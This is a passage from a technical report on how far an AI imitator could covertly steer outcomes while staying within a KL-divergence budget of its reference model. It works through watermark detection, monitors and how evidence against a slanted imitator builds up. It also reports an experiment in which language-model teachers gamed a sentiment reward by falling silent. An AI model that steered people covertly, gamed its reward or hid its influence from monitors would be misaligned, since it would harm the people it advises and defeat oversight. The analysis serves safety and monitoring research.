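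The branching factor also depends on the task. When one set of models continued stories, it was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after training on example answers and 2.17 after training on preferences. On multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, it was between 1.23 and 1.35 for base, aligned and reasoning models. The models answered those questions at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens, so the task accounts for only part of the difference. Even a branching factor of 1.3 gives a 300-token answer 79 nats of entropy, as much as 114 coin tosses (own arithmetic).

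These figures describe models rather than people, and they are lower bounds because a limited sample misses some of the rarer, more varied texts. They also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, so raw values from different model families are not comparable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts wordings rather than meanings and does not show where in a text the choices fall. For example, two successive coin tosses have the same branching factor as one choice among four options followed by a token that that choice fully determines.

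### Watermarks as a measured example

Text watermarking shows how small biases add up in real text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later work often uses as a baseline. Before each token, a random number generator divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The previous token sets the generator's starting point, so anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists later. The system then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by exp(δ).

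This is exponential reweighting with λ = δ, where f is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. The watermark therefore gives the highest possible chance of a green token at each step for its divergence. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, the chance of a green token rises to 88%, for a divergence of 0.33 nats (own arithmetic).

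The detector counts the green tokens and compares the total with what chance would produce. If half of the vocabulary is green, the score for a text of T tokens is

z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T/2).

The score z is the number of green tokens above what is expected by chance, measured in standard deviations. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted a text as watermarked if z was above 4, which ordinary text should exceed only about three times in 100,000. They used the model OPT-1.3B to generate about 500 continuations of news articles, each about 200 tokens long. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, against 100 expected by chance, which gives a z of 8.4 (own arithmetic). The detector found 98.4% of them. With δ = 1, it found 76.7%.

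Scores rise with text length T because the excess from a steady lean grows in proportion to T, while random variation grows only with √T. By the same arithmetic, a lean of 57.1% across the adviser's 200 choices produces about 14 extra favourable wordings, or two standard deviations. Even someone who knew which wording was favourable in every case would usually get a score below the watermark detector's threshold of 4 (own arithmetic).

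### Spike entropy and code

The watermark has little effect where the next token is almost certain. After "The quick brown fox", for example, the next word will nearly always be "jumps", whichever list it is on. To predict the strength of the signal, Kirchenbauer and colleagues defined a quantity called spike entropy:

S = Σ p(a) / [1 + m p(a)].

The constant m depends on δ and the size of the green list. It is 0.76 when δ = 2 and the green and red lists are the same size. Spike entropy is lowest when one token has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary. With these settings, it ranges from 0.57 to almost 1 (own calculation).

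Their use of a different measure supports the distinction between entropy and outcome spread. For a random green list that contains half of the vocabulary, the average variance of the green count at a single step is about

¼[1 − Σ p(a)²].

By this report's own arithmetic, spike entropy is approximately 1 − mΣ p(a)² when m is small, so it depends on this variance rather than on ordinary entropy. In effect, it measures the outcome spread of a steerer whose only goal is to produce green tokens.

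The news texts had an average spike entropy of 0.807. At that level, the theory guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens out of 200. Most of the texts the detector missed had low entropy. Some were near-copies of human text that the model had memorised, and others followed a template, such as a list of dates and times. The detector missed none of the three-quarters of texts with the highest spike entropy.

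Code gives a weaker signal than prose because syntax and earlier lines often determine the next token. In *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same watermark to programs and news articles. At a 1% false positive rate, the standard detector found 98.5% of the watermarked news texts, but 33.1% of the programs for one coding benchmark and 11.5% for another. The programs could be as short as 15 tokens, while the news texts had about 200, so length probably explains part of the gap.

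In theory, entropy would make a large difference even between texts of equal length. Lu and colleagues estimated an average spike entropy of 0.608 for low-entropy text, which guarantees only 107 green tokens out of 200. A text with exactly that number would score 1.0, compared with 6.0 for news (own arithmetic). They also raised the detection rates for the two sets of programs to 46.6% and 56.7%, without changing the programs, by giving more weight to tokens where the model had a real choice.

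### Variety in whole sentences

A translator may have very little choice over most individual words and still have several good ways to translate the sentence. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a watermark could use this variety. Its method, SeqMark, assigns whole sentences rather than tokens to green and red regions, and has the model rewrite a sentence until it falls in a green region or the attempts run out.

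Earlier methods of this kind worked badly for translation because they placed sentences with similar meanings in the same region. All the good translations could then be red, so the system had to choose between a bad translation and no watermark. SeqMark samples 50 likely versions of the sentence, represents each as a list of numbers and subtracts the average from each list. It then uses the remaining differences to divide the versions between the regions.

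Le and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that have a watermark with the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags. The table compares SeqMark with the token-level method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

| Task | F1, token-level watermark | F1, SeqMark |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a sentence | 45.7 | 77.1 |
| Summarising an article | 44.9 | 89.7 |
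| Writing code | 45.7 | 80.7 |

SeqMark barely reduced quality. The standard measure of translation quality fell from 87.4 without a watermark to 87.1, and the share of programs that worked fell from 33.8% to 33.6%. The token-level watermark cut that share to 15.0%. On open-ended news text, both methods detected almost all the watermarked text.

The result for single translated sentences is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flagged every text would score 67 if half the texts were watermarked (own arithmetic). The evidence from paragraphs is stronger. At a false positive rate of 1%, SeqMark's detector found every watermarked translation of eight to ten sentences, while the token-level detector found 11% of them.

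Le and colleagues attribute the difference to token-level entropy, which they say tends to underestimate the entropy of whole texts because it follows one text and ignores the alternatives. This can't be true on average, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the chain rule makes the sum of the token entropies along a sampled text an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the whole distribution. If some texts give an estimate that is too low, others must give one that is too high.

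I think a better explanation is that the two methods count different things. Suppose a 20-token sentence has two equally good translations, and choosing the first word fixes the rest. The entropy is 0.69 nats however we calculate it. If the two first words have different colours, a token watermark with δ = 2 adds 0.38 green tokens on average, against a random variation of 2.2 tokens, which comes mostly from the 19 fixed words. A watermark that favours green sentences equally strongly adds 0.38 green sentences on average, against a random variation of 0.5. Relative to the random variation, the sentence watermark's signal is more than four times as strong for the same divergence (own arithmetic).

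Even when nearly every token in a text is predictable, an imitator can still have a choice between sentences with different effects. That choice matters for steering because readers respond to what a sentence says, however few of its tokens were open to choice. Per-token averages can make the choice look negligible.

Watermarks are a much weaker guide to how far those effects would add up. Every green token adds one to the detector's count, whatever it means and however many came before it. The lists are also random, so the words they favour share no slant, and their effects on a reader should largely cancel out. A steerer would have to favour words that all support the same opinion, and a reader might respond less to each new reassuring phrase or become suspicious. If only the first 50 of the adviser's 200 choices affected her reader, the best use of 2 nats would move him by 1.4 points rather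 than 2.8 (own arithmetic).

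## Whose variability counts: one person, a population or the model's uncertainty

The adviser with 200 open choices makes each one by coin toss, so all the variation in her letters comes from her. Most imitators learn from many people, and developers usually measure divergence from a model's estimate of how those people behave. When such a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, the split may reflect one person's inconsistency, disagreement between people, or the model's uncertainty about what they would do. The entropy is 0.69 nats in all three cases, but the amount of covert steering that is possible differs.

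### A hundred consistent people

Suppose 100 advisers are each asked which of two funds a client should buy. Fifty always recommend the cautious fund, and fifty always recommend the riskier one. A client who picks an adviser at random is equally likely to get either answer, so the pooled entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even though each adviser's own entropy is zero.

An imitator of the pool could recommend the riskier fund to 57.1% of clients for 0.01 nats of reverse KL. An imitator of one particular adviser could not change her recommendation within any finite budget. A general identity connects the two cases:

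H(answer) = average of H(answer | person) + I(answer; person).

The last term, the mutual information, is the average reduction in entropy from learning who is answering. It is never negative, and here it accounts for the whole 0.69 nats.

Real people probably fall in between. If half of the advisers recommend the riskier fund in 90% of their letters and the other half in 10%, the pooled entropy is still 0.693 nats. Of this, 0.325 comes from each adviser's own inconsistency and 0.368 from differences between advisers. The variance splits into 0.09 within advisers and 0.16 between them. For an AI imitating a known adviser, the standard deviation is therefore 0.3 rather than 0.5, and a divergence of 0.01 nats from her behaviour allows a shift of about four percentage points, instead of seven, in how often she recommends the riskier fund (own arithmetic).

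Knowing which person is choosing lowers entropy on average, but can raise it for a particular person. If 99 advisers always choose the cautious fund and one tosses a coin between that fund and another, the pool's choices have an entropy of 0.03 nats, but the coin-tosser's have 0.69. An AI that imitates the coin-tosser therefore has far more room for covert steering than one that imitates the pool.

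The relevant measure of variability depends on whom the imitator replaces and what an observer knows. For a general assistant that answers as no particular adviser, the natural measure is the variability of the whole pool of advisers. If the imitator writes in one adviser's name to clients who have known her for years, they will compare its letters with hers, so the relevant measure is her own variability.

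A budget for each person is stricter than the same budget for the pool. Pooling removes the record of who gave each answer, so by the data-processing inequality, the divergence from the pool can't exceed the average divergence from the individuals, but it can be much smaller. For example, an imitator that swapped every adviser's recommendation for the opposite one would match the pool exactly while getting all 100 advisers wrong.

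Circumstances matter in the same way as identity. An adviser might recommend the riskier fund to every client under 50 and the cautious fund to everyone else. If half of her clients are under 50, her recommendations have an entropy of 0.69 nats for someone who sees only the totals, and zero for someone who also sees the clients' ages. An imitator could reverse her rule and recommend the riskier fund to pensioners without changing the totals.

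Over a long conversation, disagreement between people can also leave more room for steering than one person's inconsistency, even when it produces less entropy. If a client asks one of the 100 consistent advisers about 200 pairs of funds, the first answer reveals which kind of adviser he has, so the other 199 are predictable. The whole conversation has 0.69 nats of entropy, compared with 139 for an adviser who tosses a coin each time. Yet with a total budget of 0.01 nats, an imitator of the consistent pool could take the risky side in 57.1% of conversations instead of 50%, which adds 14 risky recommendations per conversation on average. An imitator of the coin-tossing adviser that spread the same budget over all 200 answers would add only one (own arithmetic).

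### What the model doesn't know

An imitator has to estimate a person's probabilities from a limited record. Suppose it has seen an adviser write 20 letters, all recommending the cautious fund, and that it began by treating every possible rate of recommending the riskier fund as equally likely. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that her next letter recommends the riskier fund is then 1/22, or 4.5%. After 1,000 cautious letters, it is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

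If she would never recommend the riskier fund, her entropy is zero, but the model's entropy after 20 letters is 0.18 nats. A budget of 0.01 nats measured from the model would let an imitator recommend the riskier fund in 7.8% of its letters, while no finite budget measured from her own behaviour would let it recommend that fund at all (own arithmetic).

The identity for the pool applies here too, with possible explanations of the adviser in place of people. The model's entropy is the average entropy under those explanations plus a term for its uncertainty about which explanation is right. More data shrinks only the second term. But a developer who sees only the model's probabilities for the next word can't tell how much of the entropy comes from each term.

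*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting the KL penalty at each step by how certain the original model was, so that a language model in training can explore more freely where the original was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems. The paper acknowledges that an ideal method would also account for the model's own uncertainty, and that its weighting doesn't correct an overconfident model. A penalty meant to limit steering should instead be stricter where the model is unsure, because its predictions there are the least informative about what the person would do.

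Cohen and colleagues focus on this gap between the model and the person. Their earlier example showed that it can be infinite even for a policy identical to the model. They also prove that it can be large in new situations, however much data the model has.

### After something new happens

The theorem concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical model of prediction that covers every computable explanation of the data. Each explanation here is a program that predicts the demonstrator's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The weights then change according to how well each program predicts. A second system, the agent, pursues an objective U under a limit on its total reverse KL from the imitator.

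Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. For any target value v below the best that the agent could achieve, some policy exceeds v, and its reverse KL from the imitator over the whole remaining future is less than

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, ξ is the probability that the imitator had assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code of a search procedure. One bit is 0.69 nats. (The printed theorem divides by log 2, but the proof gives Δ bits.)

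The proof builds a rival to every explanation of the demonstrator:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then switches to a policy that achieves more than v.
2. The switch adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the second program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. E has never happened, so the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can have changed the ratio of their weights.
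4. Once E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore supports the agent's preferred policy. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that this policy gives it, so the log-ratio never exceeds Δ bits.

The argument doesn't use the demonstrator's entropy. Even if she did the same thing every day, the imitator would still have to allow that she might behave differently after E. It gives simple behaviour the most weight, because simple behaviour takes few bits to describe.

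More training data helps very little. It only leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the simplest new event in the last month of a person's life with the simplest in the second month after birth, and point out that self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent can also wait for such an event, copying the imitator exactly until then, which uses none of its budget.

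How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ. Code for a search procedure and an objective could easily take 1,000 bits (125 bytes). The theorem would then guarantee a suitable policy only for budgets of 693 nats or more, far above the 10 or 20 nats in the experiment with the simulated teacher. But a budget of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 693 nats after about 69,000 tokens (own arithmetic). The theorem is therefore a serious warning about small per-token allowances over a long deployment, but has little bearing on a tight limit for a system's whole lifetime. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, but argue that problems with such a careful reasoner should make us wary of practical systems as they become more careful.

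### The silent teacher

The simulated-teacher experiment tested part of this argument on an ordinary language model. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, was the teacher's reference policy and also wrote the student's lines. A separate program scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. Cohen and colleagues trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

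The teachers learned to say nothing. If the student also says nothing, the program scores the empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Short exchanges also leave room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teachers could establish this pattern and also switch from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, they used almost the whole budget on moving towards silence and succeeded only some of the time.

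Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent added very little divergence. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget fixed, silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had halved. They conclude that developers should think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

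GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher with the smaller budget. The untrained base model counts as a teacher with a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Smaller budget judged better | Smaller budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

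The experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot while its divergence from a model stays small. It doesn't show covert steering, since anyone reading the transcript would notice that the teacher never speaks. Cohen and colleagues add that the experiment doesn't test one part of their theory, the idea that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple.

They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was more than 10 nats from the people behind the data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. But they didn't search the training data to check. Mixtral learned from text by a huge number of writers, and some of that text must be broken transcripts with missing lines. The experiment can't show whether the early silences were possible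 because Mixtral was uncertain about what a teacher would do, or because they picked out a rare but real kind of document, much as the first answer picks out one of the 100 advisers.

Cohen and colleagues presented their experiment at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, but nobody appears to have replicated it. On the forum LessWrong, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, in which a tiny change to a picture changes a classifier's label. The reader suggested also penalising text whose high-level summary looks abnormal. By the data-processing inequality, limiting how far the text diverges from the model's own text already limits how far any summary diverges from the model's own summaries. The extra penalty would therefore help only if the reference for summaries came from a better source than the model that wrote the text.

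### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator in the travel agency example, which uses the lowest probability among plausible models and otherwise asks for help. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rank all candidate models by their current weight and count a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. In one run, after 1,000 steps, the leading model assigned a probability of 22% to a particular restaurant choice, while the other plausible models ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest figure, 11%.

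This closes the gap between the model and the person as long as the true policy is among the plausible models. The cautious imitator's probability for an action is then never higher than the person's, so any other policy is at least as far from the imitator as from the person:

KL(policy ‖ person) ≤ KL(policy ‖ cautious imitator).

If the person never does something, the imitator gives it a probability of zero. For the adviser with 20 cautious letters, it is still plausible that she never recommends the riskier fund, so the imitator would ask her rather than recommend it. The true policy stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

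The remedy removes only the room for steering that comes from ignorance, so any room that comes from real variety in behaviour remains. Suppose an adviser chooses between two funds by tossing a coin, and every plausible model gives each fund a probability of 50%. The lowest probability for each fund across the models is then also 50%, so the imitator never asks for help. A system that stays within 0.01 nats of this imitator can still raise the probability of recommending one fund from 50% to 57%. Under this remedy, the demonstrator's own variability again sets the limit, as assumed in the claim about entropy.

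Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also bound the reverse KL divergence between events under the imitator and events under the demonstrator. A short calculation explains the form of their result. Suppose the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with probability θ at some step. The cases where the imitator acts alone add at most the demonstrator's probability of an action to that action's total probability, and the cases where she chooses add θ times her probability. The total is therefore at most 1 + θ times her probability, so the divergence at that step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is no more than θ. Summed over all steps, the divergence in nats is at most the expected number of questions.

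The sum of θ³ over all time provably has a finite expected value, so the total divergence over t steps grows at most in proportion to t^(2/3). Over a period 1,000 times as long, the limit on total divergence is 100 times higher, and the limit on average divergence per step is a tenth as high.

With 487 questions, the total divergence in the travel agency is at most about 487 nats over 32,768 steps, or 0.015 nats per step. The published formula gives a limit of about 6 × 10^19 nats if all half a million candidates start with equal weight (own arithmetic). This limit is enough to prove that the imitator improves in the long run, but it is far too loose to use as a divergence budget.

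### The price in questions

In the travel agency, the imitator asked about only 4% of recommendations (own arithmetic). Christiano objected that the number of questions could be enormous for a real person. Suppose there are N candidate models, one of them correct, and N decisions. On most decisions, a single wrong candidate disagrees with all the others. On one decision, which looks just like the rest, the lone dissenter is right and all the others recommend the same catastrophe. A safe imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions then grows like 1/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. If w is 2^−100, that is about 10^30 questions (own arithmetic).

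The proven bound is even worse, because α has to be smaller than w, which makes the bound grow like 1/w⁴. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness, but argue that the worst case requires wrong models that are almost always right and make their mistakes one at a time. If half the candidates confidently expect one action and half expect another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the true model. At that rate, about 100 observations would overcome a starting weight of 2^−100 (own arithmetic). Watching the demonstrator for an initial period could therefore remove most wrong candidates quickly. It would not remove candidates that match her perfectly until some rare occasion, and those matter most for safety.

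The imitator must ask more questions to reject a wrong model when the person's behaviour varies. If the adviser never varies, one letter is enough to reject a model that confidently predicted something else. If she chooses by tossing a coin, a model that gives the riskier fund a 57.1% chance is almost right. With two equally weighted candidates and α at 10^−14, as in the travel agency, rejecting the biased one takes about 3,200 of her own choices. The imitator would ask about 7% of the time, so it would need around 45,000 decisions to collect them (own arithmetic). Steering by ordinary actions would naturally take the form of slight biases in open choices, and this method rules out such biases most slowly.

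*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that some assumption about the demonstrator is unavoidable. In general, a learner either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the demonstrator could avoid one. But if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, both the rate of questions and the extra risk approach zero over time. The method measures the distance between situations instead of maintaining weights over models, which avoids an often impractical calculation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea, with an agent that acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

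These results offer little protection against slight steering. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the person has one fixed action for each situation, so their entropy is zero. The method is designed for an adviser who always halts a dangerous trade, rather than one who picks between two reasonable funds.

Nobody has a practical version of the cautious imitator for language models. Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate one is an open question, and suggest that an ensemble of models may be a step in the right direction. They hesitate to recommend an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations.

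*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the nearest method that runs on existing models. It samples an output from one of k models chosen at random and computes the probability that each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. However "unsafe" is defined, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. With R = 10, this bound allows a rise from 1% to 10%, so the method suits very rare harms much better than slight biases.

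Free text makes agreement difficult. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, in which case the method mostly abstains. The cautious imitator may also stop too often if it works one token at a time. If its plausible models leave a 1% chance of asking a question at each token, it would finish only 5% of 300-token letters without asking one (own arithmetic). Readers of the LessWrong discussion objected that people might happily reward an AI for curing malaria by steps that none of them would take, and an imitator restricted to what they might do could not take those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit superhuman performance.

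### When the model varies less than the people

Uncertainty makes a model's behaviour more varied than its demonstrators', but later training can make it less varied. The low branching factors of aligned models suggest this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, in its theoretical model, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty makes the policy collapse onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

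Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, examine self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher, a copy of itself that has seen one correct answer to the question as a demonstration. At its optimum, ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reweights answers exponentially by reward, which preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct answers. Self-distillation instead multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on how much the sampled demonstrations make the teacher favour it. A common type of answer appears more often as a demonstration, so it can become even more common.

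Suppose that a model writes one kind of correct answer 60% of the time and another kind 40%, and that seeing an answer of either kind multiplies the teacher's odds of that kind by four. Without a KL penalty, the best student writes the first kind 66% of the time. If each student becomes the next teacher, the share rises to 76% in the second round and 86% in the third (own arithmetic).

The self-distilled models showed a similar loss of variety in experiments. When finding paths through a graph, they used the smallest range of routes, even when their demonstrations came from other models with more varied answers. On science questions, Olmo-3-7B's average first-try accuracy was 69.1% after self-distillation and 62.0% after reinforcement learning. But the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts was lower after self-distillation, at 75.5% compared with 84.0%. Nicolicioiu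 and colleagues also found that entropy per token was a poor guide to this loss, since the self-distilled models had lower entropy than the others on the graphs but higher entropy on the science questions.

Both sides of the comparison were models, so the study doesn't show that either was less varied than people. If a model is less varied than its demonstrators, a divergence budget around it is tighter than their variety would suggest, but the budget is measured from a policy that has already moved away from them. A model of the 100 advisers might recommend the cautious fund 99% of the time. A budget of 0.01 nats around that model can raise the riskier fund's share only from 1% to 2.7%. Compared with the advisers, the model has already lowered that share by 49 points, with a reverse KL of 0.64 nats (own arithmetic). This shift is influence even if nobody chose its direction, and a monitor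 that used the model as its reference policy would record it as zero.

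## When steering stays hidden, and what would reduce the room for it

A monitor with the right reference policy could still miss this shift if it checked one letter at a time, because a human adviser might have sent any one of the letters that favour the cautious fund. Steering can be covert in the sense that each output looks acceptable to the person who reads it, or in the sense that the whole record of outputs is statistically indistinguishable from the demonstrator's.

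### Acceptable letters and a suspicious record

Suppose a professor writes reference letters for equally good students. She calls half of the men and half of the women "outstanding", and the rest "capable". Her imitator calls every man outstanding and every woman capable. Each letter is reasonable, so an employer who receives one has no reason to complain. If there are as many men as women, the totals also match hers. But anyone who sorts the letters by gender will soon notice the difference, because the professor would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the same pattern in ten letters (own arithmetic).

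Earlier language models leaned in this direction without being told to. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) cites research showing that professional documents more often describe women with words like "compassionate" and men with words like "leader", and that readers generally find people described in the second way more hirable. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compared biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters written by people with those written by language models. People and models both described men in more assertive terms than women, but the largest gaps were in the models' texts. In reference letters, people showed much less bias than the models. Newer models may behave differently.

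An imitator's record can also match the professor's exactly and still include unacceptable letters. If she puts the wrong student's name in one letter out of 100, a perfect imitator will do so too.

Influence is a difference in expected outcomes, so an imitator whose record matched the demonstrator's in every respect, including who received which letter, would have no influence. Steering can therefore be permanently covert only in the first sense, and in the second it stays covert only while the record is too short to reveal it.

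### How evidence builds up

An observer can treat a record as a test between two hypotheses: either the demonstrator is acting as usual, or the imitator is steering. For each choice, the observer divides the imitator's probability of making it by the demonstrator's, and then multiplies the ratios together. Their logarithms add up, so each choice contributes

ln [q(a) / p(a)]

nats of evidence against the imitator. When the imitator is acting, the average contribution is the reverse KL.

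If the adviser recommends the riskier fund in half of her letters and an imitator recommends it in 57.1%, the divergence is 0.01 nats. Each letter for the riskier fund adds 0.13 nats of evidence that the imitator is writing, and each letter for the other fund removes 0.15. The imitator recommends the riskier fund more often than the other, so the evidence grows by an average of 0.01 nats per letter. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats, takes about 690 letters.

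The evidence builds up just as slowly if the demonstrator is nearly deterministic. Suppose an imitator raises the probability of a rare choice from 0.1% to 0.8%, which also gives a divergence of 0.01 nats. Each ordinary choice then removes 0.007 nats of evidence and each rare one adds 2.1, so the evidence again grows by an average of 0.01 nats per choice. The table compares how much the imitator achieves before the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1 on average (own arithmetic throughout).

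| How often the demonstrator picks the option | How often the imitator picks it | Choices until 1,000 to 1 | Extra picks by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 690 | 49 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 690 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 690 | 5 |
| Never | Any rate above zero | Until the first pick | 1 |

The demonstrator's variability therefore doesn't change how quickly a given divergence comes to light. It changes what the imitator gains in the meantime. For a small divergence of b nats per choice, the square-root law gives

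influence per nat of evidence ≈ σ√(2/b).

For a given divergence per choice, the spread of outcomes determines how much influence an imitator has per unit of evidence against it, so the stakes matter too. Over 690 borderline loans, the imitator of the loan officer would gain applicants about $490,000. Over 690 warnings, the imitator of the plant operator, who rarely presses the emergency stop, would cost the plant about $49 million, though the average evidence against each imitator would be the same (own arithmetic).

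A slighter lean takes much longer to detect. At 51% instead of 50%, the adviser's imitator diverges by only 0.0002 nats per letter. The evidence reaches 1,000 to 1 only after about 34,500 letters, when the imitator has made 345 extra recommendations. An observer who could combine the records of 100 copies of the imitator would need only 345 letters from each. If a single imitator leaned to 55%, a fully informed observer would have 1,000-to-1 evidence after about 1,380 letters and 69 extra recommendations (own arithmetic).

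These figures are averages, so the observer will often have to wait longer. After 690 letters at an average of 0.01 nats each, the evidence has a mean of 6.9 nats and a standard deviation of 3.7 (own arithmetic).

### Actions the demonstrator never takes

The last row of the table describes the clerk who never writes a wrong account number. A single payment to the accomplice makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so it exposes the imitator at once. An imitator that sends 1% of payments to the accomplice may escape notice for a while, but the chance that none of its first 690 payments goes to the accomplice is only 0.1% (own arithmetic).

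The observer also has to know that the clerk never makes this mistake. If the observer has only a record of 1,000 correct payments, by Laplace's rule a wrong number gives a likelihood ratio of at most about 1,000 to 1, rather than infinity (own arithmetic).

Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, gave an early account of machine-text detection as a test between two hypotheses. They fixed the rate at which the test mistakes human text for machine text. For n independent tokens, the chance of missing machine text then falls roughly as

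exp[−n × KL(human ‖ model)].

This is the forward KL, because the observer misses the model only if the model's text happens to look like typical human text. The clerk's imitator has a forward KL of 0.01 nats per payment, and its chance of going unnoticed falls at the rate the formula gives. When a model only slightly changes the probabilities of common choices, forward and reverse KL are almost equal.

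Varshney and colleagues concluded that models with lower log loss are harder to tell from people, since lower log loss means lower forward KL. Better training reduces the influence an imitator can have per choice, but it also increases the number of choices an observer needs to tell it from a person.

### What a real observer doesn't know

The figure of 690 choices is for an observer who knows the demonstrator's probabilities and the direction of the steering. Not knowing the direction is the smaller problem, as long as the observer can list the possibilities. If there are a million, the observer can calculate a likelihood ratio for each and average them. The average is at least a millionth of the ratio for the correct direction, so this adds at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the evidence required. That raises the number of choices needed from 690 to at most about 2,070 (own arithmetic).

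Not knowing the demonstrator's probabilities is a more serious problem. If the observer has to estimate the adviser's habits from a record of her letters as long as the imitator's, both records must be about twice as long as before (own arithmetic). More data doesn't help if the observer's model of the adviser is wrong. If the model puts her rate of recommending the riskier fund at 43% when the true rate is 50%, even a faithful imitator will appear to favour that fund.

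With free text, an observer knows neither the probabilities nor the direction exactly. Practical detectors instead score a text, for example by how predictable it is to a language model, and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three such detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. The human passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews, and two open models wrote the machine passages. They set a separate threshold for each length so that the detectors would flag about 5% of human passages. The best detector flagged 11% of the machine passages at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200.

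They also derived a formula for how long a passage a detector needs. The length grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average scores of human and machine tokens, so halving the gap quadruples the length. This is also why a slight lean takes so many letters to detect. They extrapolated that the simplest detector would need passages of about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of those written by machine, well beyond the lengths they tested.

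The right baseline also depends on the kind of text. At 50 tokens, with a single threshold for all three sources, the simplest detector flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia but only 0.8% of those from the news. An auditor who compared one professor's letters with an average over all professors could make the same kind of mistake.

These detectors test whether a machine wrote the text, not whether the machine is steering. If clients already know that a machine writes their adviser's letters, the observer has to distinguish a slanted imitator from a faithful one, and the two may differ much less than a chatbot and a Wikipedia editor do. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) proves a related theoretical guarantee of reliable detection, which requires more sentences when a larger share of the machine's text is consistent with human writing.

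Observers can compensate by judging a source over time instead of one text at a time. A crude way is to flag the source as soon as a detector flags any of its texts. Even if the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human texts, this rule would wrongly flag a human author within 300 texts about 95% of the time (own arithmetic).

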